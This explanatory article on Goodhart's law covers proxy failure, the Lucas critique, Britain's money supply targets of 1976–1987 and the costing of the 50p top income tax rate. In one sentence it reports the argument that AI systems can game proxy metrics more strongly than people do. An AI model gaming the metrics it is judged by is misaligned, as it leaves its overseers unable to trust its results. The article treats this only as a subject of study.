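# Goodhart's law in economic policy: targets, tax changes and machine learning

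## Proxies, objectives and behavioural responses

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and other writers have since applied it to school tests, university audits and machine learning. It matters in economic policy because governments often cannot see or directly control the things they care about, so they act on something they can measure, such as the money supply, taxable income or a household's poverty score. Such a policy can go wrong because the measure leaves out something that matters, or because people behave differently once the measure has consequences for them.

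A hypothetical seaside town charges visitors £2 for each night in a hotel. Visitors stay a million nights a year, so the tax raises £2 million. The council wants to increase the charge to £3, and its treasurer multiplies the new rate by the same million nights to forecast revenue of £3 million, a gain of £1 million. This is a static costing, which applies the new rate to the old tax base (whatever the tax falls on, here hotel nights) and assumes that nobody reacts to the change.

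Now suppose the higher charge reduces the number of nights by a tenth. The council collects £3 on 900,000 nights, or £2.7 million, so it gains £700,000. The fall of a tenth in the base removes three tenths of the expected gain, because the council collects an extra £1 on each of the 900,000 remaining nights (£900,000) but loses the £2 it used to collect on each of the 100,000 missing nights (£200,000). If a third of the nights disappeared, the council would gain nothing. Economists express the size of such a response as an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes.

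The treasurer assumed that the tax was meant to raise revenue. On that view, revenue was the council's objective function, the quantity that a policy maker chooses a policy to raise or lower. An objective function may be written down as a formula or may only show in how people judge success. But the council might care more about reducing crowding on the streets in August. Crowding is hard to measure, so the council might track registered hotel nights instead. That count would be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the council cares about.

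### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when the Reserve Bank of Australia invited him to a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He had noticed that relationships between money and national income were breaking down in many countries, most sharply for whichever measure of money the central bank targeted. He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

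Goodhart has never claimed much for the sentence. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir, Goodhart (1997) called it a jocular footnote and remembered it in a stronger form, in which the regularity "will collapse" rather than tend to collapse. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account reposted by a central banking blog, he described it as a throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

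The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. She took the idea from a chapter that Keith Hoskin published in 1996.

Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two quantities. When that relationship collapses, officials can no longer predict one quantity from the other, though statisticians may still measure both accurately. Strathern's claim is about a single measure and what it represents, and it applies only when someone is trying to meet a target.

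Suppose that restaurant takings in the seaside town have always risen and fallen with hotel nights, so the council pays for cheap coach tours to help the restaurants. Hotel nights go up, but the coach parties eat in their hotels and the restaurants take no more than before. The relationship between hotel nights and takings has broken down, as Goodhart described, though the count of nights is still accurate. If the council instead promises hoteliers a bonus for filling 80 per cent of their rooms, and some of them sign in guests who do not exist, the count itself becomes inaccurate, which is the problem Strathern described. Her version is too strong if taken literally, since a council that sets itself a revenue target can still count the money, but it usefully draws attention to the people who supply the numbers.

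The social scientist Donald Campbell had also warned that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more corruption it attracts. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with noting the problem first and Goodhart with identifying it independently.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published a related argument about econometric models, which are sets of equations that economists estimate from past data. The equations might describe how much households spend out of their income, or how much firms invest at a given tax rate. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* summarises the argument as a syllogism. The equations describe decisions that people made to suit the circumstances they expected. A new policy changes those circumstances, so people decide differently. The equations therefore change with the policy, and an economist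 who uses the old ones to forecast its effects will get the wrong answer.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained the point with American football. A team has four attempts (downs) to move the ball ten yards, and a team still near its own end on the fourth will normally kick the ball away. Sargent imagined a season in which the Houston Oilers did so almost every time. Someone who knew nothing about football could predict next week's kick from that record. But if the league announced a change to six downs, the record would be useless for predicting what the Oilers would do on the fourth, because it would no longer be their last attempt.

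Lucas's tax example shows how large the error can be. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how American firms respond to an investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Their method treated every credit as permanent, but governments that use the credit against recessions want firms to know that it will end, so that they buy equipment sooner.

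A firm that buys a £1,000 machine with a 10 per cent tax credit saves £100. Lucas used a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and wear of 15 per cent a year. At those rates, the saving is worth £114 after a year, and the firm still owns £850 worth of machine. If the credit is permanent, new machines will be just as cheap next year, so the used machine will sell for £85 less than it otherwise would, and the net advantage from the credit is only £29. If the credit lasts for a single year, the firm avoids that loss and keeps the full £114.

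Expectations also affect the years without a credit. Suppose each credit lasts one year and the next arrives after five years on average. In any year without one, firms face a one-in-five chance of losing £85 by buying too early, an expected cost of £17, and so they hold back. When the credit arrives, that cost disappears as well, and the total change in the firm's position is £131. In Lucas's notation the change per pound of credit is

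1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate of wear, q is the chance that a credit appears next year if there is none now, and p is the chance that an existing credit continues. A permanent credit that nobody expected (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29. The temporary one (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31.

Extra investment in the model is proportional to this number, so a forecaster who assumed permanence would understate the effect by a factor of about 4.5. Lucas offered the figure only as an order of magnitude. He had assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected more realistic delays to lower the ratio somewhat.

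This example involves no target, proxy or cheating. The Lucas critique concerns any estimated relationship that depends on what people expect, so it applies to more than static costings. If the seaside council had measured a fall of a tenth after an earlier, permanent rise in its hotel tax, that figure would be a poor guide to the effect of a surcharge for one summer, which visitors could avoid by waiting until the next. Goodhart's law is broader in another way, because it also covers the conduct of the authorities. The paper *Goodhart's law* points out that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct to do so, or ignore manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate.

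How much the critique matters depends on how well people understand the policy. Lucas accepted that when officials follow no announced pattern, people learn what the policy is only gradually, and economists cannot forecast the response. He concluded that officials who want to predict the public's behaviour should follow publicly known rules. Goodhart agreed that people do not repeat the same error for ever, but he called it ridiculous to assume that everyone knows the true model of the economy. He argued that people learn largely by watching one another, which can produce herding and sudden shifts. If he is right, publishing the rule is not enough to make the response predictable, and the response in a policy's first year may be a poor predictor of the response in its fifth.

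### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart noticed a pattern but did not say what produced it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms that can produce the pattern. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M, and acts on M.

Regressional failure occurs because the metric equals the goal plus a random error, so a regulator who picks the highest scores partly selects for lucky errors. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves of the same width, luck accounts on average for half of a winner's lead over the average. An export ministry that gives grants to last year's fastest-growing firms will fund some that only had one big order. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. It may also explain part of what Goodhart saw, since central banks had picked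 the measure of money with the steadiest record among several candidates, and that steadiness was probably partly due to chance.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the metric outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. The regulator may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or the relationship may change at extreme values. For example, a government that finds higher incomes in towns with more bank branches may copy the town with the most branches, but that town may be a tax haven, where the usual relationship between branches and income doesn't hold.

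Causal failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. Two things can be correlated because one causes the other or because both have a common cause, and a regulator who sets one of them directly may end the correlation. For example, a ministry might see that rich districts have paved roads, pave the roads in poor districts, and find that incomes there don't change.

Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. They may exploit a metric they know the regulator will use, or the regulator may pay them according to the metric, leading them to raise it without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story, which they treat as doubtful, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. For example, if a city pays landlords for each flat they insulate, they may divide one flat into two on paper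 to be paid twice.

These mechanisms often occur together, and in all of them the damage depends on how strongly the regulator optimizes for the metric. The paper argues that the problem is especially serious in artificial intelligence because AI can optimize more strongly.

### How people respond

Taxpayers can make a forecast wrong without intending to. Most are trying to pay less or to spend their money elsewhere, and they can do so in several ways. The seaside town's 100,000 missing nights might break down as follows.

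| Response | Nights | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing less | 40,000 | Visitors stay at home or shorten their holiday |
| Moving away | 25,000 | Visitors sleep in the next town, which has no tax |
| Shifting in time | 20,000 | Visitors come in December, before the new rate starts |
| Relabelling | 10,000 | Owners register hotel rooms as serviced flats, which the tax does not cover |
| Evading | 5,000 | Owners take cash and declare nothing |

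Doing less and moving away are real responses, because the activity itself changes. Relabelling and evading are reporting responses, because only the records change. A shift in timing can be either. If a tax changes in January, a visitor who travels in December instead is making a real response, while a hotelier who puts a December date on a January bill is making a reporting response. Economists use the term "forestalling" for moving income or purchases to a date before a tax change.

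Forestalling also distorts the first year's results, because the 20,000 early visitors paid the old £2 rate in the year before the rise. In later years, when visitors can no longer come early to pay the old rate, the town has 920,000 taxable nights a year if nothing else changes, and the gain rises from £700,000 to £760,000. A council that judged the tax by its first year would overestimate the permanent loss.

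The accounts show only that 100,000 nights have gone, but the remedy depends on why they went. A wider legal definition would bring the serviced flats back into the tax, and inspections would recover some of the cash trade. Taxing the nights that moved to the next town would require a county-wide tax. Enforcement cannot recover the nights lost because people stayed at home.

People often confuse two ways a proxy can fail, which call for different tests. A proxy may omit something from the start. If most of the August crowd arrives by train in the morning and leaves in the evening, hotel nights were always a poor proxy for crowding, and the council could have learned this from old records before it changed the tax. Or a proxy may be sound until people react to it. While nearly every overnight visitor slept in a registered hotel, the register counted overnight visitors well, but it became less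 accurate when owners took rooms off it. Old records could not have shown this, because owners did not yet have a reason to take their rooms off the register.

A better measure, such as a count of people at the station, can correct an omission. To counter a reaction, the council has to raise the manipulation cost, which is how difficult or expensive it is for a person or firm to change the recorded feature that a decision depends on. The same gap can cause both problems, which is probably why people confuse them. For example, the register never covered serviced flats, but this did little harm until the tax gave owners a reason to use them.

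Governments design many taxes to change behaviour, so a response can be what they intended. If the council wanted quieter streets, the 40,000 nights that nobody took are a success. A response is a failure when the objective or the forecast left it out. The objective was too narrow if the council was supposed to care about the whole county but counted 25,000 nights in the next town as a reduction in crowding. If the treasurer relied on the static costing, the forecast omitted the response, and the council has already promised to spend the £300,000 that never arrived.

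## Britain's money supply targets, 1976 to 1987

Goodhart's remark came from a failure he had watched from inside the Bank of England. In 1970 he was the main author of a study suggesting that the Bank could control the money supply with interest rates, but by the end of 1973 the relationship behind that advice had broken down. British governments still published money supply targets from 1976 to 1987, hoping to bring down inflation.

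The first target was for M3, which counted the public's notes and coins and all UK residents' deposits with banks in the United Kingdom. At the end of 1976 the government switched to sterling M3 (£M3), which left out deposits in foreign currencies. Economists call these measures broad money because they include savings deposits that earn interest. M1, a narrow measure, counted only cash and deposits that people could withdraw on demand.

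### The case for M3

Suppose people always hold money worth four months of their income. If the money supply grows by 10 per cent, they will spend the extra until the nation's income, in pounds, has also grown by 10 per cent. If output can grow by only 3 per cent, prices must rise by about 7 per cent. In practice, how much money people hold also depends on interest rates, so economists estimate a demand-for-money function, an equation that relates money holdings to incomes and interest rates. M3 was a useful proxy for future inflation only if that equation was stable.

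The historian Needham writes in *The 1981 Budget* that the Bank set up a group to test this in October 1968. Its members were initially hostile to monetarism, the view that the growth of money determines inflation. But they found that the ratio of income to money had been fairly stable, and that changes in the money supply came before changes in incomes. Their 1970 report treated this timing as provisional evidence that money affected incomes. The evidence was weaker than the report suggested, because firms may borrow when they expect to earn more, so money can grow before incomes without causing them to rise.

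Officials also liked M3 because, unlike M1, it was linked to the government's accounts. Fforde (1982), an adviser to the Governor, explained the link in *Setting monetary objectives*, a conference paper that the Bank printed in 1983. Apart from minor items, growth in M3 equals government borrowing, minus the government debt that the public buys, plus bank lending to the private sector, plus net inflows from abroad. A limit on M3 therefore put pressure on the Chancellor to borrow less.

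### The reform of 1971

Late in 1971 Edward Heath's Conservative government introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. It abolished the ceilings on bank lending that had applied for most of the 1960s and ended an agreement among the main banks on the interest rates they paid and charged. The Bank of England would now control the money supply through interest rates, as its research suggested it could.

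In March 1972 the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, announced that he wanted the economy to grow by 5 per cent in real terms. The Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by about 20 per cent to keep interest rates from rising much, and officials turned this forecast into an unpublished target. M3 grew by 27 per cent that year. The following year it grew by 25 per cent, although the target was no more than 15 per cent.

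The equations were based on data from years when ceilings had limited bank lending. Once banks were free to compete, they decided how much to lend and then bid for large deposits to fund the loans. A rise in interest rates was supposed to make people hold less money, but it now also raised the return on many of the deposits in M3. Heath resisted higher rates, partly because he feared that more expensive mortgages would disrupt his pay talks with employers and unions. Rates still rose sharply in June 1972 and again in the summer of 1973, but M3 kept growing fast.

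The equation for predicting and controlling M3 had collapsed by the time Goodhart made his remark in 1975. But the link between M3 and later inflation had never looked better, because inflation passed 25 per cent that year, about two years after the surge in money. Fforde pointed out that higher energy prices, and pay deals that rose with prices, had contributed a good deal to this inflation. Needham quotes a former Bank director who could find no other episode in a century when British broad money predicted inflation so accurately.

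### A target without an equation

Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor, announced a 12 per cent target for M3 in July 1976, during a crisis of confidence in the pound. In December, when he borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, he replaced it with a range of 9 to 13 per cent for £M3. The Bank of England no longer had an equation to justify such numbers. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) cites an internal note of 1977 that found no simple equation for the demand for M3. In 1975 a Bank director, Kit McMahon, had hoped that a published target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck." Hotson, a former Bank economist, describes the targets as "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies."

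Goodhart himself supported annual targets. According to Hotson, he argued that politicians almost always wanted to delay a rise in interest rates, and that a target might counteract this. This is consistent with his law, because a government can be held to a published number even when that number no longer predicts anything. But he objected when economists claimed that targets could do more than this. In October 1979, after reading a proposal for targets several years ahead, he drafted but never sent a letter to one of its authors, calling this way of picking numbers "breath-taking in its irresponsibility."

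### The corset

Late in 1973 ministers had told the Bank of England to find a way of controlling M3 that did not rely on higher interest rates. It came up with the supplementary special deposits scheme, better known as the corset. The Bank used its M3 target to set a limit on the growth of each bank's interest-bearing deposits. As a penalty, a bank that went over the limit had to leave extra money at the Bank without interest. This made it costly for banks to attract the deposits they needed for further lending.

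Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow £1 million and its bank has reached the limit. An ordinary loan would add £1 million to total bank deposits, and so to £M3. Instead, the manufacturer writes a commercial bill, which is a promise to pay a fixed sum in, say, three months, and the bank guarantees it for a fee. An insurance company with money on deposit buys the bill. The money moves from the insurer's account to the manufacturer's, so total deposits and £M3 stay the same. The insurer now holds a bill that is almost as safe and as easy to turn into cash as a deposit.

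This was largely a change in reporting, since firms still borrowed and spent but less of the credit appeared in the figures. *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, a 1982 Bank of England review, judged that the corset had largely contained the growth of wholesale deposits, the large sums for which banks bid, but had tended to divert banking business into other channels. Needham goes further and says the corset's designers knew its effect on £M3 was only cosmetic. If he is right, officials were helping to distort the figure that financial markets used to judge them.

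The government also had to guard against banks expanding early to get a higher limit. In February 1978, when the scheme was dormant, a Treasury minister told the Commons that it could return without notice and that the new limits might run from a date before the announcement (Hansard, 1978). The scheme returned later that year.

In October 1979 Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government abolished exchange controls, which had restricted the movement of money abroad. A British bank could now send as much business as it liked to its Paris branch, which made the corset useless. The Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, scrapped it in June 1980. The Bank had estimated that £M3 would rise by about 3 per cent as diverted lending came back onto banks' books. It rose by 5 per cent in July and by a further 2.9 per cent the next month.

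### Four years of targets at once

The timing was awkward, because in March 1980 Howe had launched the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which set targets for £M3 growth four years ahead. The target range was 7 to 11 per cent for 1980/81 and fell by one percentage point each year, to 4 to 8 per cent for 1983/84. Its main architect, the junior Treasury minister Nigel Lawson, was relying on the announcement itself, not a new equation, to change expectations, so that employers and unions would settle for smaller pay rises. The strategy was the kind of publicly known rule that Lucas had recommended, and Hotson traces it partly to theories of rational expectations. But it needed people to believe it, and that depended on the government hitting its targets.

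The government missed the first target, for 1980/81, by eight percentage points according to Needham, which implies growth of about 19 per cent if he measured from the top of the range. The end of the corset explains only part of this. After officials had allowed for returning loans, £M3 was still growing at an annual rate of 16 per cent in July and 17 per cent in August.

The recession also pushed up £M3. Fforde described how the government's deficit widened, companies went on borrowing from banks, and households saved more, which helped banks finance both. High interest rates may have added to its growth at first. Wood, in *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, noted that for at least three months a rise in rates could increase bank lending, because firms borrowed to pay the interest.

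The Bank's lending rate had stood at 17 per cent since November 1979, and by January 1981 the pound was 20 per cent higher than when the Conservatives took office. Gross domestic product fell by 5.9 per cent in the recession and manufacturing output by 15 per cent. Needham blames the recession mainly on monetary policy, and partly on the price of oil and Howe's first Budget. Judged by £M3, however, policy looked too loose. It looked tight by another proxy, the monetary base, which consists of cash and the banks' own balances at the Bank of England and had been shrinking in real terms since mid-1979.

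Gordon Richardson, the Governor, compared £M3 to a thermometer that shows warmth when there is frost on the ground. Ministers had come to a similar view. They cut the lending rate to 16 per cent in July 1980, 14 per cent in November and 12 per cent in March 1981, although £M3 was above its target range each time. If they had followed the target strictly, they would have raised rates in the middle of a slump.

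Inflation peaked at 21.9 per cent in May 1980 and fell to 12.6 per cent by March 1981. In 1983 it averaged less than 5 per cent. According to a popular monetarist rule of thumb, prices follow money after about two years, so the rapid growth of £M3 in 1980/81 should have produced high inflation around 1983.

### The record

The table compares targets with results for the years with comparable figures. It includes the two unpublished targets that followed the 1971 reform. The 1986/87 figure comes from a House of Lords question in October 1986 (Hansard, 1986), and the others come from Needham.

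| Year | Measure | Target growth (%) | Actual growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | M3, unpublished | 20 | 27 |
| 1973/74 | M3, unpublished | 15 or less | 25 |
| 1976/77 | £M3 | 9–13 | 8 |
| 1977/78 | £M3 | 9–13 | 16 |
| 1978/79 | £M3 | 8–12 | 11 |
| 1980/81 | £M3 | 7–11 | about 19 |
| 1986/87 | £M3 | 11–15 | 18 (annual rate, October 1986) |

Monetary Frameworks, a website that classifies countries' monetary policies, counts misses in six of the eleven years from 1976/77 to 1986/87, and never more than two successes in a row. Even this count probably overstates the government's success. A new target usually started from the level £M3 had reached, so the government seldom had to reverse an overshoot. The government also changed its planned ranges. The range for 1983/84 was 4 to 8 per cent in the original Strategy, but by 1982 the government was planning for 7 to 11.

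The government also began to hold £M3 down by selling the public more debt than it needed to cover its borrowing, which drew money out of bank deposits. It used the surplus to buy commercial bills from the banks. Critics alleged that this let company treasurers borrow cheaply by issuing bills and deposit the proceeds at a profit, which would have raised £M3 again. In 1985 the Bank of England thought such trades had not been a major distortion, and a minister repeated its opinion in Hansard.

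Lawson, by then Chancellor, suspended the £M3 target in October 1985. According to a written answer in Hansard (1986), £M3 grew by 123 per cent between May 1979 and March 1986, which is about 12.5 per cent a year. Incomes grew much more slowly. In an October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor of the Bank of England said that the ratio of income to broad money had been falling by 4 per cent a year since 1980.

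### Would M3 have failed without a target?

Britain deregulated its banks in the same years as it tried to control M3, so the relationship might have failed without any target. The first breakdown supports this view, because the equations failed as soon as the 1971 reform took effect, before the government had published any target. Later changes in M3 also had causes that had little to do with targets. For example, the main banks began to offer mortgages on a large scale in 1981, which increased their lending and therefore £M3.

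M1 offers a rough comparison because it was not a target in the 1970s. Its relationship with income survived while M3's broke down, as Goodhart's law would predict. But by 1982 a Bank economist had concluded that the M1 equations were useless for policy too. The government had added M1 to its targets that year, but Hotson attributes the failure to structural changes such as banks paying interest on current accounts.

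In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor estimated an equation for £M3 that included the interest rate on new high-interest cheque accounts. The equation showed no break after the 1971 reform and forecast well from 1981 to 1985. This suggests that demand for money was more stable than it looked, and that officials had left out a relevant variable. The equation would not have helped them much in 1980, however, because Taylor could choose the extra variable after seeing which innovation had mattered.

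Deregulation therefore probably explains most of the failure, and the corset is the clearest evidence that control itself distorted the measure. But deregulation and control are hard to separate. The government adopted the 1971 reform partly because the Bank's equations suggested that interest rates could replace lending ceilings, and the reform then destroyed the relationship on which those equations relied. This is closer to the Lucas critique than to cheating by banks.

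The Bank's own assessment was mixed. Fforde admitted that relationships in finance seemed more likely to change than to stay stable, but he thought that the government could not have begun such a determined attack on inflation without a firm monetary target. Afterwards, in his view, the government's refusal to stimulate demand was what mattered, whether or not £M3 stayed in its range. Needham is harsher, and argues that £M3 was the wrong choice because a strategy based on credibility needed a target the government could hit. Hotson thinks that Healey's looser system might have survived if the Conservatives had kept to annual targets and let the markets interpret the misses.

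### After £M3

The Budget of March 1987 set no target for broad money. The government was already keeping the pound close to the German mark, an unannounced policy that lasted until March 1988. In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which committed it to keeping the pound within set limits against other European currencies. It had to leave in September 1992, when it could no longer keep the pound within those limits.

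From 1993 the government set a target for inflation itself, and in 1997 it gave the Bank the power to set interest rates to meet it. The Bank still has to forecast how its decisions will affect prices, but it no longer promises to control a proxy. According to Monetary Frameworks, the Bank has mostly hit its targets since 1997, with overshoots in 2011 and from late 2021 to 2023.

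## Taxing the highest incomes and fortunes: Britain's 50 per cent rate and California's billionaire tax

Officials who costed Britain's new top rate of income tax in 2009 had an equation for how people would respond, which the Bank of England no longer had when Britain set its money supply targets in the late 1970s. They cut their revenue forecast by nearly two thirds to allow for the reactions of people on high incomes. The tax still seems to have raised less than they forecast, though economists disagree about how much less. A similar argument began in 2026 over a proposed tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, with revenue estimates ranging from about $30 billion to more than $100 billion.

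### How much a top rate can raise

Suppose a government taxes income above £150,000 at a rate t and then raises t by one percentage point. If nobody reacts, it collects an extra penny on every pound above the threshold, which is called the mechanical gain. But high earners now keep less of each extra pound, so some will work less, move abroad or find ways of declaring less. As with the seaside town's missing hotel nights, the government loses the full rate on each pound they no longer declare.

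The size of the loss depends on two numbers. One is the taxable income elasticity, e, which is the percentage change in taxable income when the share of an extra pound that the taxpayer keeps changes by one per cent. The other, a, measures how thick the top of the income distribution is. It equals the average income of people above the threshold divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. If people above £150,000 have an average income of £374,000, a is £374,000 divided by £224,000, or 1.67. If there were more very high incomes, the average would be further above the threshold and a would be closer to 1.

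Now take a taxpayer on the average income, z, and call the threshold z*. A small rise in the rate, dt, brings a mechanical gain of (z − z*)dt. It also reduces the share that the taxpayer keeps, 1 − t, by the fraction dt/(1 − t). Taxable income therefore falls by e·z·dt/(1 − t), and the government loses t times this amount. Since z equals a(z − z*), the loss is the mechanical gain multiplied by a·e·t/(1 − t), and the government is left with

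mechanical gain × [1 − a·e·t/(1 − t)].

If a is 1.67 and e is 0.46, a government that already charges 40 per cent loses 51p of each pound it would otherwise gain from a small rise. At 50 per cent it loses 77p. The gain disappears altogether when

t = 1/(1 + a·e),

and beyond that point a higher rate loses money. With a at 1.67, this revenue-maximising rate is about 63 per cent if e is 0.35, 57 per cent if e is 0.46, and 46 per cent if e is 0.70. A government would want to go that high only if it gave no weight to what top earners lose.

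These percentages cover all the taxes on an extra pound, so comparing them with the income tax rate alone overstates the room for an increase. In 2012, for example, a British employer paid National Insurance, a payroll tax, of 13.8 per cent on top of a high earner's salary, and the employee paid another 2 per cent. An extra £100 of salary therefore cost the employer £113.80. With income tax at 40 per cent, the government took £55.80 of this, or 49 per cent. With income tax at 50 per cent, it took £65.80, or 58 per cent. That combined rate of 58 per cent was about five points below the peak if e was 0.35, and just above it if e was 0.46.

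Taxes on spending complicate the calculation further, because someone who retires early will probably spend less and so pay less VAT, unlike someone who only moves income into another year.

### The Treasury's forecast

The Labour government announced in its 2009 Budget that it would tax income above £150,000 at 50 per cent from April 2010. About 300,000 people had incomes above this threshold. The top rate had been 40 per cent since 1988.

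*The 50p income tax rate*, Browne's presentation for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), put the static estimate of revenue, which assumes no change in behaviour, at £6.8 billion a year. It put the Treasury's forecast, which allowed for such changes, at £2.7 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster since 2010, described later estimates from the March 2010 Budget. These put the static figure for 2012/13 at £7.5 billion, of which the Treasury expected to lose £4.9 billion to changes in behaviour. The Treasury had assumed an elasticity of 0.35, which meant that high earners' taxable income would fall by 5.9 per cent.

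The Treasury therefore expected to lose 65p of each pound of the static gain. The formula gives a similar loss, 67p, at a rate halfway between the old combined rate of 49 per cent and the new one of 58 per cent.

The main alternative was an elasticity of 0.46, which the economists Mike Brewer, Emmanuel Saez and Andrew Shephard had estimated in 2008 from changes in top rates between the 1960s and the 1980s. It implied that taxable income would fall by 7.7 per cent rather than 5.9 per cent. This small difference had a large effect on the estimated yield, which dropped from £2.7 billion to £0.6 billion when the OBR adopted almost the same elasticity in 2012.

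### A year's notice

Both elasticities describe a lasting response, but the Treasury's costing left out a temporary one. High earners had almost a year's notice of the new rate, so anyone who could choose when to receive income had good reason to take it before April 2010. A company director due a £100,000 bonus in May could save £10,000 in tax by paying it to herself in March.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), later estimated that people had brought forward £16 billion to £18 billion of income in this way. BBC News' *Budget 2012* (2012) reported that the main method was for company owners to take dividends early. Among people with incomes above £150,000, dividends rose by 78 per cent in 2009/10 and fell by 73 per cent the next year, according to Browne. HMRC put the group's total income at £116 billion in the last year of the old rate and £87 billion in the first year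 of the new one.

The OBR estimated that forestalling added £6.1 billion to the tax due for 2009/10 and took £7 billion off the tax due for the following three years. The difference, about £1 billion, was a permanent loss. The rest had only moved between years, but it made the public accounts hard to read. The OBR explained in a later review that the early dividends raised receipts in 2010/11, because people who file tax returns mostly pay about nine months after the tax year ends. That was the first year of the 50 per cent rate, so anyone who judged the rate by that year's receipts would have included tax paid at 40 per cent on income that people had taken early to avoid the new rate.

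### HMRC's estimate

In 2011 George Osborne, the Conservative Chancellor, asked HMRC to find out how much the new rate was raising. HMRC could see from tax returns how much high earners had paid, but not how much income they would have declared if the rate had stayed at 40 per cent.

Browne and Phillips (2017), in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, describe how HMRC tried to fill this gap. HMRC used records from 1995/96 to 2008/09 to relate growth in incomes above £150,000 to growth in incomes between £115,000 and £150,000 and growth in share prices. It then used this relationship to predict what the top group would have received without the 50% rate. In 2010/11 the group's actual income was about £20 billion below the prediction. Browne had pointed out a weakness in this comparison in 2012. If someone cut their declared income from £160,000 to £149,000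 to avoid the new rate, their income would be added to the group that HMRC was using as an unaffected benchmark.

HMRC then had to separate the part of the missing £20 billion that people had already taken in 2009/10 from the part that was a lasting response. It looked at people whose income from a particular source, such as dividends, had been steady for three years. If their income from that source in 2009/10 was less than twice the usual amount, HMRC assumed that all the extra had come from 2010/11. If it was more than twice, HMRC assumed that one normal year's income had come from 2010/11 and the rest of the extra from later years.

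On this basis, HMRC attributed £12.3 billion of the shortfall to forestalling and £7.7 billion, about 8 per cent of the group's income, to a lasting response. People now kept 50p of each extra pound instead of 60p, a fall of about 17 per cent, which gave an elasticity of 0.48. HMRC concluded that the tax was "yielding around £1bn or less" and might be losing money. Osborne announced in March 2012 that he would cut the rate to 45 per cent from April 2013.

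### Two years of data and two answers

HMRC had used the returns of people who filed promptly. Browne and Phillips later repeated the analysis for the IFS with complete records for 2010/11 and a further year of data. The complete records showed that the comparison group's income had fallen by 4 per cent in 2010/11, whereas HMRC's early data had shown a 6 per cent rise. This suggested that top incomes would have fallen somewhat without any tax rise, and it reduced the estimated shortfall to £16.2 billion.

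Browne and Phillips first kept HMRC's assumption that 70 per cent of the early income had come from 2010/11, which gave a lasting response of £4.3 billion and an elasticity of 0.31. When they applied the same method to 2011/12, the lasting response was £13.8 billion and the elasticity was 0.83. With a = 1.67, an elasticity of 0.31 gives a revenue-maximising combined rate of 66 per cent, which would mean the 50 per cent rate raised a useful amount of money. An elasticity of 0.83 gives 42 per cent, which would mean even the old 40 per cent rate was too high to maximise revenue once National Insurance was included.

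High earners seemed unlikely to have become nearly three times as responsive in a year. Browne and Phillips thought it more likely that HMRC had assigned the early income to the wrong years. Anyone who had taken a full year's dividends in advance would have had none to report the next year, but some of the people assumed to have done this did report dividends. When Browne and Phillips used what people reported, they found that only about 45 per cent of the early income had come from 2010/11 and a further sixth from 2011/12. The rest belonged to later years. The table shows how much the elasticity depends on this split.

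| Where the early income came from | Elasticity from 2010/11 data | Elasticity from 2011/12 data |
|---|---|---|
| 70% from 2010/11, 30% from 2011/12 (HMRC's split) | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 45% from 2010/11, one sixth from 2011/12, the rest later | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Half from each year | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The 50 per cent rate lost money in both years on their preferred split, shown in the middle row. But people may also have delayed some income. The government had described the rate as temporary, and shortly before the end of the 2011/12 tax year it confirmed that a lower one was coming. If people delayed as much income from 2011/12 as they had brought forward from it, the estimate of 0.95 falls to 0.80. A different guess about the split lowers it to 0.40.

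The shortfall in any year of the 50 per cent rate could therefore include income that people had already taken, income that they were holding back for later, and income that was permanently lost. Tax returns show only the total. Economists would normally wait for the temporary effects to fade, but the rate lasted only three years. Forestalling depressed incomes at the start and anticipation of the cut depressed them at the end, so they did not settle at their long-run level in any year.

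The statistical uncertainty was also very large. Browne had calculated in 2012 that, on HMRC's model, there was a one-in-three chance that the revenue-maximising rate was either below 30 per cent or above 75 per cent. Browne and Phillips produced estimates that were no more precise and could not rule out an elasticity of zero. They also pointed out that some of the missing income would be taxed eventually, because people who paid more into a pension or left profits in their company would owe some tax when they took the money out.

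The Treasury missed the forestalling entirely, and its elasticity of 0.35 was probably too low, since most of the later estimates are higher. But the evidence does not establish that the 50 per cent rate lost money.

### The cut to 45 per cent

When costing the cut, the OBR accepted an elasticity of 0.45, which put the revenue-maximising income tax rate at about 48 per cent. The cut took the rate from just above that level to just below it, which makes little difference to revenue, so its estimated cost was only £0.1 billion a year. The estimate was so low largely because officials had just used the same elasticity to conclude that the 50 per cent rate raised less than the government had thought. That reassessment took about £2.5 billion a year off the income tax forecast.

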